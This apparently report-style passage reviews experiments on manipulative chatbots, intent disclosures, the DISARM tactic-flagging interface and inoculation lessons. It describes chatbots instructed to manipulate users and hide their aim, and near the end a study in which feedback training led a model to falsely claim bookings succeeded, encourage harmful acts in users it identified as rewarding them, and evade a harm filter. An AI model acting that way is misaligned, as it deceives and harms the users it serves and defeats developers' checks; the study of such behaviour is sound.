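The sceptic's better argument is what people did with their money. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 15% of people in each chatbot group agreed to donate part of their bonus to a matching cause, against 12% of those who read the cards, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the health experiments, 10% to 11% of people in all three groups gave up money to try the supplement. The chatbots made a clear difference only in finance, where 60% to 62% of people who used them invested their bonus, compared with 52% of the card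 readers. These results suggest that changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to commit money. The book experiment doesn't fit this pattern so well, because the chatbot changed what roughly 41 in 100 people chose, but they were choosing a book to keep, not giving anything up.

Shen and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all measured the effects within minutes of the conversation and did not check again later, so their studies don't show how long the effects last. People may have been going along with the chatbot out of politeness, or may have forgotten its arguments within days.

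Shen and colleagues cite one study with contrary evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used conversations with an AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the change lasted. But that AI argued openly against false beliefs, so the study is better evidence that the effects of open argument last than that the effects of manipulation do. It's also not clear that the effects need to last. Ruth's chatbot only has to change her mind until she pays for the yearly plan. People often don't reverse a decision even when they can. In the persuasion arm, most of those who had kept a book still kept it after learning which titles the chatbot was promoting.

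The most serious objection is that much of the shift towards the chatbot's side may come from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues can't rule this out, since they count anyone who shifted, whether a scare tactic or a sound reason moved them. They cite two large studies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of factual information, and Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about voters. Akbulut and colleagues' own policy results fit this explanation, since the chatbot told not to deceive anyone used few manipulative cues and moved people about as far as the other chatbot did.

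The sceptic seems to be largely right about the obvious tactics, at least on political topics. There, guilt, fear and false urgency added little to the effect of one-sided argument. Even if a warning taught everyone to spot those tactics perfectly, most of the chatbot's influence would remain.

The rest of the influence wasn't necessarily honest, because the eight cues don't include flattery or the caveats that the chatbot in the book experiment attached to rival titles. Each caveat may be true, but a person who thinks the chatbot is neutral has no reason to ask what it has left out, as he might with a salesman he knows is on commission. To measure how much of the effect depends on hiding the chatbot's aim, an experiment could give two groups the same arguments and tell only one group the aim.

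## Warning people during the conversation

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave a chatbot the same instructions for every participant but told only some of them beforehand what it was trying to do. Those participants' views shifted about half as much as the others' did. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made no real difference.

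"Warn the user" can therefore mean very different things. Ruth, the lonely subscriber whose wellbeing app had instructions to stop her cancelling, might see any of these:

| Kind of warning | What Ruth might read | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "You are chatting with an AI." | Nothing new |
| Intent disclosure | "This chatbot has instructions to talk you out of cancelling." | The aim |
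| Live flag | A tag reading "emotional pressure" under the sentence about what the two of them have built | The tactic, while the chatbot is using it |

### What people learn from a label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026, days before the EU began requiring that users be told when they are dealing with an AI. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

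One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that they were talking to a chatbot. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated this message throughout the chat. The last group saw the same card with the chatbot's aim and instructions added, and a banner about the aim.

| | No notice | Label | Label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
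| Average shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Correctly recalled the label or the intent notice | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | about 4.6 | about 4.5 | about 5.2 |
| Agreed that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 3.2 |

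Before collecting data, the researchers decided to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points as practically nil. They then used an equivalence test to check whether the results ruled out a larger effect. Adjusted for people's initial attitudes, the label's effect on persuasion was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. A label might still weaken persuasion by a point or two, but probably not by four.

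Nearly all the people who saw the label remembered it, but they didn't learn much from it, because almost everyone without a label also knew they were talking to an AI. Of the people who had no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one.

This can't be the whole explanation, though, because labels also fail when people do learn something new from them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies. GPT-4o had written all the arguments, but the researchers told some people that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label.

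The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Persuasion was about one point lower with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Older participants reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons.

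Findings on labels vary somewhat. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with such a label. But people's opinion of a message can differ from its effect on them, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the effect directly. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have made their label more flattering than a plain one.

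A label is still useful to someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. But it does little to protect people from being steered, because they can know that the adviser is a machine without knowing its goal.

### What changes when people know the aim

The longer card began with a highlighted box that read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, explained that the chatbot had instructions not to mention this, and quoted those instructions. A note added that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions.

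The intent notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people shown the notice didn't recall it afterwards, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the reduction among those who took it in was closer to 8.6 points.

People who were warned didn't escape persuasion by leaving early, since they wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice. Compared with people who saw only the label, they reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. This is roughly what the persuasion knowledge model predicts when people recognise an attempt to influence them.

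They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it. Even after reading that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds and hide this, people on average leaned towards disagreeing that it had tried to manipulate them. They may have thought that an argument from facts wasn't manipulative, whatever its purpose. A study that asked only about manipulation would have missed much of the notice's effect.

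The disclosure combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also can't show whether people got better at judging arguments. A chatbot that argues from facts may be right, and a warned person may discount its sound arguments along with its weak ones. But not all of the claims such a chatbot makes are true. The researchers took their prompt from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a fact-checking system rated only 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this kind of prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts.

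To find out whether a disclosure improves judgement, researchers would have to vary both the disclosure and the quality of the arguments. A good disclosure would reduce the effect of false and one-sided claims more than that of true and balanced ones. If it reduced both equally, it would only make people harder to persuade, and a health service's truthful vaccination chatbot would lose as much influence as a company's misleading one.

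### Why a sponsor label did less for people choosing a book

In the book experiment described earlier, a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book by 5.7 percentage points. The chatbot had raised that share about 41 points above chance, so they removed roughly 14% of its influence. At the upper end of the interval, 15.2 points, they would have removed 37%.

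One possible reason is that people in the two experiments learned different things. The book buyers knew that the chatbot would promote some products and could see which ones, but "Sponsored" is a familiar label that appears beside many good products. People in the policy experiment read the chatbot's instructions, including the line about hiding the aim, which sounds much more suspicious.

To act on a warning, people also need opinions or information that didn't come from the chatbot. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a flat tax can keep the opinion she already had. But a shopper choosing from thousands of unfamiliar books has no prior opinion, and most of what she knows about the alternatives comes from the same chatbot. The label showed her which books had a sponsor but couldn't show that the chatbot had undersold the others.

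How the researchers measured the effect may matter too. When a person's enthusiasm for a policy falls by half, her rating on a 100-point scale moves half as far, but a person whose enthusiasm for a promoted novel falls by half may still like it slightly better than the rest and choose it. People can also give a cautious rating to show that they weren't fooled, whereas the book buyers could keep what they chose.

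Lacking other information to rely on seems the most important of these reasons, because the chatbot in the book experiment did much of its steering through how it described the alternatives. Nobody has tested this. An experiment could show one group of book buyers the chatbot's full instructions, and another group the same instructions plus neutral descriptions of every book. If only the second group chose differently, a warning about advice on unfamiliar things would need to come with independent information.

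### Flagging tactics as they appear

If a chatbot's intent is disclosed only at the start, users still have to work out which of its sentences serve that intent. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM that points out those sentences during the conversation.

1. The user chats normally until the chatbot has replied three times.
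2. After a pause for reading, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It explains that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social. Tags appear under earlier replies that used a tactic, and a short tutorial explains the features.
3. From then on, each manipulative reply carries a small tag. The user can ignore it or open the reply.
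4. An opened reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may work on the reader and describes the hidden aim it may serve.
5. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counts the affected replies and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. It stays folded in a corner until the user opens it, and appears in full at the end.

The researchers arrived at this design after interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype. Participants rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, which they described as overwhelming, and preferred short tags attached to the text they were already reading. One had felt the chatbot pushing "but I didn't know how" until the tag made it clearer.

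In the main experiment, 488 Americans each chose a topic and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half the participants had DISARM. People without it moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

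| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| The advice was biased | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.2 | 3.2 |

People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups. DISARM therefore didn't make its users less sure of what they thought, although they had barely moved towards the chatbot's view.

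Learning about the manipulation afterwards didn't fully make up for not knowing at the time. When the researchers later revealed the hidden aim to everyone, people without DISARM lowered their opinion of the advice but still rated it better than the DISARM users did. They also remained more willing to act on it (3.6 compared with 2.8).

The result is impressive, but DISARM users saw a full report on the manipulation just before they rated their belief again, so some may have reported less change because they knew what the researchers were studying. The interface also disclosed both the hidden aim and the tactics, and Smith and colleagues didn't test the two separately. Comparing the 78% reduction here with the 50% reduction in the policy experiment doesn't show that flags work better than an intent disclosure, because the chatbots, topics and aims were all different.

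### What people do once they see the flags

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages that the DISARM users sent into categories. In 40.5% of messages, people carried on with the conversation. In 28.4%, they disputed the chatbot's claims, for instance by asking for sources or explaining that the advice didn't suit them. In another 24%, they tried to change how it was answering, often by asking for something more specific. Only 4.6% of messages challenged the chatbot's motives.

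These figures probably understate how much people resisted after the warning. The total comes to about eight messages per person, and participants sent seven to ten, so the count appears to include messages from before the first notice. The researchers didn't sort the messages of people without DISARM, who may have asked for sources just as often.

DISARM users who more often carried on without objecting tended to move further towards the harmful belief (a correlation of 0.28). This doesn't show that arguing back protects people, since those who already disagreed had more reason to argue. Challenging the chatbot's motives had no clear link with which way people's beliefs moved. The findings suggest that a warning needn't get users to investigate those motives. Asking the chatbot "What are the other options?" may be more useful than asking whether it is manipulative.

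### The missing detector

Before every reply, the chatbot had to write a plan stating which tactic and which hidden aim it would use, if any, and the DISARM interface read that plan to identify the tactic. The researchers chose this design so that they could test the flags without also testing a detector.

An independent app or browser extension would have only the text. Smith and colleagues tried working from text alone in a pilot, where two of them separately labelled 100 replies. They agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.352 and 0.486). A classifier based on a language model scored barely better than chance against their labels (between 0.010 and 0.106), and the researchers then dropped it.

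A better model might do better, but the disagreement between the two people would still be a problem. A developer can't train or judge a detector well if careful readers don't agree on the right answer. And if two researchers who study manipulation can't agree on which tactic a reply contains, a user like Ruth can't easily check whether a flag is right and has to take it on trust. No one in the interviews rejected a tag outright, but people may accept a plausible label whether or not it is correct.

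A chatbot's plan, like its instructions, is an imperfect standard for checking judgments about manipulation. The model may not follow the plan, and steering that comes from training may not involve one.

For now, warnings can most practically come from whoever can read the chatbot's instructions. A company that runs a model for other businesses could check those businesses' instructions for sales targets and show users a notice when it finds one, without having to identify guilt or flattery in individual sentences. This check wouldn't catch everything, but it would have caught the instruction about Ruth's subscription.

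### False alarms, habituation and dishonest notices

Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so the experiment can't show how the flags would affect trust in an honest one. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, and the errors were independent, a conversation with ten harmless replies would have a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Users who see false warnings that often may stop believing the chatbot or the warnings.

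Distrust of one chatbot may spread to others. After the debriefing, agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind had fallen by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale among DISARM users, and by 0.06 points among the others. That may be a reasonable response to a manipulative chatbot, but people might also come to distrust honest ones.

People also get used to warnings. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to computer-security alerts after repeated exposure, and several of their interviewees expected repeated warnings to become a burden. Both experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether an intent disclosure would still work the fiftieth time someone opened the same app. A notice that appears only when something has changed, such as a new sales target, should stay effective longer than one that appears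 every morning.

Some disclosures may backfire. Smith and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people who knew of an adviser's bias gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow it even though they distrusted it. They also worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", in which people stay with a manipulative chatbot because the flags make them feel safe. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether the flags would have made them leave.

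A company can also write a notice that is accurate but useless. Ruth's app could display "Our assistant may mention subscription plans", which is true but leaves out the instruction to talk her out of cancelling. The researchers in the policy experiment quoted the real instructions, whereas a company would choose its own words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. But an audit of the instructions would miss steering that comes from training.

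### Reminding companion users that they are talking to a machine

Some states require companion apps to repeat the identity label. Under New York law, a companion chatbot must show a notice at least every three hours that it isn't human and "is unable to feel human emotion". California has a similar rule that focuses more narrowly on minors, Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University told Higley in *Ask the expert* (2026).

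Campos-Castillo and Laestadius argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that such reminders may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder meant to reduce that attachment could increase it.

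They also fear that a reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier, since it tells her that her only companion isn't real. They warn that in extreme cases it might contribute to suicidal thoughts. Laestadius told Kokal, in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), that users of the companion app Replika were most distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion.

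Others favour reminders, including an expert panel of the American Psychological Association, which has encouraged developers to include them. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that researchers who study chatbot addiction think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. However, 98% of people in the policy experiment knew this without a label. They were adults who take online surveys, though, and a child or a confused user might be less sure.

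Laestadius complicates her own case by pointing out that someone can know that a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Such a person already knows that the chatbot is "not a human", but the statement that it is "unable to feel human emotion" contradicts something she half believes. The second statement might therefore have more effect, for better or worse, so researchers should test the two separately.

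Neither side has strong evidence. People who fear harm rely largely on users' accounts, individual tragedies and inferences from research about confiding, while those who hope for benefit have little more than intuition. In the policy experiment, the label didn't noticeably change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, but they spent only a few minutes with an unfamiliar campaign bot, so the result is very weak evidence about relationships that have lasted months.

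The sceptics are probably right that a reminder alone won't prevent attachment in people who already know they are using an AI. Their warnings about severe harm are more speculative, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify testing reminders carefully before making them frequent. A reminder would not have helped Ruth much, because she knew she was talking to a machine but not that it had instructions to keep her paying.

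### How to design a warning

1. Find out what users don't know. Ask people who have seen no warning whom they were talking to, what the chatbot wanted and who was paying for it. If 98% already know a fact, leave it out or keep it small.

2. Decide where the facts will come from. Use the chatbot's actual instructions if you can get them. If you have only the text of the conversation, measure how often readers agree with one another before you build a detector, and don't show users a tactic that the readers can't agree on.

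3. State the aim in one specific sentence. Ruth needs "This chatbot has instructions to persuade you to keep your subscription", not "Responses may reflect commercial interests". Say so if the chatbot also has instructions to hide this.

4. Show the notice before the chatbot starts persuading, and keep a short version on screen. Put the full instructions one click away. If you flag single replies, attach the flag to the words concerned and let people finish reading first.

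5. Give people something to do next. Offer a neutral comparison, a question such as "What are the reasons against this?", or a direct link to the cancellation page. In a severe case, help them leave the conversation.

6. Plan separately for people in distress. A notice about a sales aim can wait while someone is describing a crisis, but the sales pitch must stop too. Have clinicians review the wording, and watch for distress during the trial.

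7. Compare the warning with no notice and with an identity label, and include an honest chatbot as well as a manipulative one. If people resist both equally, you have taught them distrust. Measure what they choose or pay for, not only what they think of the chatbot.

8. Recruit enough people. If attitudes vary as much as they did in the policy experiment, you need about 165 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, and about 655 for a three-point one.

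9. Test it again after several weeks of ordinary use. Check whether people still read the notice, and have someone outside the company compare it with the chatbot's current instructions.

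## Teaching people beforehand

The company behind Ruth's app has strong reasons not to warn her about its chatbot's instructions, but others can teach people about manipulative tactics without its help. If Ruth had learned about these tactics a month earlier, she might have recognised the guilt trip herself.

### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. In this theory, people who have met a weakened attack on their beliefs should withstand a stronger one later. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal, because people have no practice in defending them. Reading weak arguments against toothbrushing, along with replies to them, protected people much better against a later attack than reading more arguments for it, which gave little protection.

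A lesson based on this theory usually has three parts. For a chatbot that sells by guilt, they might be:

1. A forewarning: "Some chatbots will try to stop you cancelling a subscription."
2. A weakened example: the learner reads a clumsy version of the tactic, such as "After all I've done for you, you're leaving?"
3. Practice in refuting it: the learner explains why that sentence is no reason to pay, or reads somebody else's explanation.

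In their 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found that inoculated people resisted a later attempt to persuade them better than untreated people did, by 0.43 standard deviations on average. A typical inoculated person would therefore be more resistant than about two-thirds of untreated people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes teaching people about AI in this way, stresses their finding that the protection extended to arguments the treatment hadn't mentioned. That would be useful against a chatbot, which can keep rephrasing a tactic. Banas and Rains also found that more threatening forewarnings didn't significantly increase resistance, although inoculation theory predicts that they should, so there is little reason to frighten people.

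Most of this evidence concerns messages written by people, and much of the recent work concerns misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that a conversation with a chatbot mixes helpful and manipulative replies, and that the user has to act while it is still going on. Someone who can spot a manipulative post may not do as well in such a conversation.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

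The best-known inoculation lesson is Bad News, an online game in which players pose as producers of misinformation for about 15 minutes. Its developers, including Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, found that players afterwards rated posts that used common manipulation techniques as less reliable. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) reported that such a game also helped when the misinformation seemed to come from a news outlet on the reader's own political side.

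Lower ratings for manipulative posts could reflect better judgement or just more suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed earlier studies with signal detection methods to find out which. When the true and fake items were comparable, the inoculation games made players more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from fake. Four other teams then repeated one of the original Bad News experiments with more true tweets. In all four repeats, players believed false tweets less, but their belief in true tweets fell by the same or nearly the same amount.

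The game's defenders replied with a much larger analysis. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, counts only eight studies in the critics' reanalysis and quotes the defenders' conclusion that inoculation works "without inducing response bias".

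The larger analysis is good evidence that inoculation can improve people's judgement, but not that every lesson does. Van der Linden co-wrote it and helped develop Bad News, and independent teams that repeated that game's test got a worse result. Anyone who writes a new lesson about chatbots should assume, until a test shows otherwise, that it might only make people suspicious.

Practice with feedback might help, since it shows learners when they have wrongly flagged something true. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, again including Roozenbeek and van der Linden) found that adding such exercises to the games improved discernment. But when Modirrousta-Galian (2023) tested practice with feedback on 282 people, it did no better than Bad News or no lesson.

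Even people with real skill at spotting tactics may still believe false claims. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made them better at identifying it. They became better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Ruth could also learn to spot a guilt trip and still believe the false midnight deadline.

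### Lessons about chatbots

Few experiments have taught people about chatbots in particular, and there seem to be none in which people practise on a manipulative chatbot and meet a different one weeks later.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran the largest trial and used the shortest lesson. They had 3,208 Americans discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Just before the conversation, some of them read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

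The warning reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which people without a warning moved. The 48% is an average of 32 separate percentages, from topics on which people moved by very different amounts, so the size of the benefit depends on how the results are averaged. In the second of the two studies, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

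General trust in AI didn't change significantly, falling by less than a point out of 100, whereas it fell among people who used the DISARM interface. But neither these studies nor the DISARM experiment included an honest chatbot.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller lesson, a 15-minute tutorial in which people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the reply that would earn the higher reward. They also produced persuasive messages about losing weight, much as Bad News players produce misinformation. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Immediately afterwards, each of the 274 participants talked to one of three chatbots.

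| What the chatbot did | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a donation to Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Asked for money without a specific cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Recommended a "Featured" hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three together | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall difference was only just significant after adjusting for people's backgrounds, and none of the three separate differences was significant. People knew no real money would change hands. The tutorial also lowered donations to a real charity about as much as payments to a chatbot that offered no charitable cause, which looks more like general resistance than good judgement.

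The tutorial doesn't seem to have worked by helping people recognise manipulation, either. People who took it rated their understanding of AI higher than the others did, but not their ability to realise when AI was influencing them. Their scores for AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, didn't predict who gave in.

People who took the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which Fan and colleagues find encouraging. But the rating measured only whether people thought they had enough information to decide. The researchers classified 15% of that chatbot's sentences as using scarcity and 23% as using biased information, so it isn't clear that a higher rating is a good result.

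Warning people about flattery has been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise. The confidence intervals don't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot caused in political discussions.

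One possible reason is that the banner didn't make people feel any less understood. Another is that a flattering chatbot agrees with the opinion the user already has, so even if she discounts its praise, she still thinks she was right.

Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic may not fully protect even perfectly rational users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who had this knowledge. They soon noticed heavy sycophancy, but they still ended up with false beliefs more often than with a chatbot whose errors were unrelated to their views. A simulation can't show how often this happens to people.

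Two studies in schools dealt with chatbots' mistakes rather than manipulation. In one, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some final-year students received a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't significantly reduce this rate.

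In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 of 116 pupils attended a two-hour workshop two days before a science task. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, the workshop covered sycophancy as well as errors. Pupils who attended asked follow-up questions more often than those who did not (59% against 28%) and were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. This was the longest lesson and the only one with a delay before the test, but the study was small.

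These trials leave much the same gaps:

| Trial | Delay before the test | Check for false alarms | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | None | None, as every chatbot was persuasive | A donation choice, averaged into the attitude score |
| Fan and colleagues | None | Indirect, through the charity appeal | Hypothetical payments and hotel choices |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | None, as the banner stayed up | None, as every chatbot was sycophantic | Only the intention to make amends |
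| Puppart and Aru | None | Yes, half the suggestions were correct | Answers to puzzles |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Two days | Partial, through judgements of answers | Questions asked during the task |

### Distrust of sound advice

In Puppart and Aru's study, students who had read the lesson ignored more of ChatGPT's correct suggestions than the other students did. The lesson made them miss right answers without helping them avoid wrong ones.

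Urging people to be sceptical can have a similar effect. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with the help of an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Calls for distrust didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

More specific teaching may avoid this. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health advice. Both lessons made people less inclined to ask it riskier health questions but didn't change their willingness to ask safer ones. The trial measured only people's intentions, but a lesson about manipulation could similarly teach people when to be careful, such as when a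 chatbot discusses buying something from its own maker.

### How long lessons last and whom they reach

No trial of lessons about chatbots has tested people weeks later, so estimates of how quickly the effects fade have to come from older research. Banas and Rains found that inoculation was as strong after a moderate delay as immediately afterwards, but weakened after two weeks. Rakoen Maertens found that the effect of the game Bad News lasted at least three months in people who took regular tests, but faded within two months in people who didn't (reviewed in Tech4Humanity Lab, 2025). The tests probably worked as boosters, since they made people use what they had learned.

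If lessons about chatbots fade at a similar rate, one taught in September will be of little use to Ruth in December unless something reminds her of it. A good time for a reminder would be when she gets a renewal notice or first talks to a new app.

Lessons also have to reach the people who need them. Most of the adults in the chatbot trials came from online research panels. In the study by Fan and colleagues, about three-quarters used AI more than once a week and only 12 of the 274 were 65 or older. Even though the study paid $12 an hour, 156 of the 469 people who started it dropped out or failed the first attention checks. An unpaid, voluntary lesson would presumably lose more. Ayre and colleagues deliberately recruited people without a university education. Schools can reach pupils who would never look for such a lesson.

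Short videos can reach far more people. Researchers showed 90-second clips as adverts to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Chatbots could also do some of the teaching. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that prepare people for false claims about elections, though not for manipulation by a chatbot.

### A specification for a lesson and its trial

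The lesson:

1. Concentrate on moves that are hard to see, such as faint praise for the alternatives or a compliment that leads to a sale. Guilt trips and false deadlines make good first examples, but in the political experiments they added little to one-sided argument.
2. Show equal numbers of manipulative and honest replies, matched for warmth and length. Let learners judge each one, then tell them whether they were right.
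3. Add ten minutes with a practice chatbot that has a hidden aim. Afterwards, reveal the aim and have learners find the sentences that served it.
4. Teach one habit for real conversations: before paying or deciding, ask for the case against and check one important claim somewhere else.
5. Repeat a few minutes of practice within two weeks, and again every couple of months.

The trial:

1. Compare the lesson with an unrelated one of the same length, and with a warning of a few sentences like the one Orchinik and Rand used. If the lesson does no better than the warning, use the warning.
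2. Have half of each group meet a manipulative chatbot and the other half an honest one with good advice to give. Present the test as a separate study, so that people aren't looking for manipulation.
3. Test some people on the same day and others after two months. Don't test the same people twice, because the first test may act as a booster.
4. Give people a real choice with their own bonus money. Report d′ and the criterion, along with how often people followed bad advice and how often they refused good advice.
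5. Decide in advance how many refusals of good advice would make the lesson a failure.
6. Recruit enough people. Detecting a fall from 59% to 48%, as in the study by Fan and colleagues, takes about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of success. With three lessons, two chatbots and two delays, that makes about 3,700 people at the final test.
7. Include older people and people who rarely use AI, and report how many of those invited started the lesson and how many finished it.

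## Getting findings to developers

Warnings and lessons don't change the chatbot, so users still have to defend themselves against it. The companies that train the models and write their instructions could change it, but first they have to find out what is wrong. They can learn this from user ratings, public complaints, benchmarks, their own tests and reports from outsiders. Each channel loses some of the information a developer would need.

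### User ratings

If Ruth had given her chatbot a thumbs up on the evening it used a false deadline to persuade her to stay, a company that trained its model on such ratings would have rewarded the model for that tactic.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained it to produce more of the kinds of replies these users liked and fewer of the kinds they disliked, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

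Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model claimed to have made the booking. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing.

In another version of the therapy test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them and gave them harmful replies, while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

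Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

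Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their results show what training on ratings can do but not how often it happens. Evidence from real users has since supported part of their argument. Claude's users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices, and in a randomised experiment, people rated sycophantic replies more highly. Neither finding shows that any chatbot on the market singles out vulnerable users, but a company looking only at average ratings would probably miss a chatbot that did.

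### OpenAI's sycophantic update

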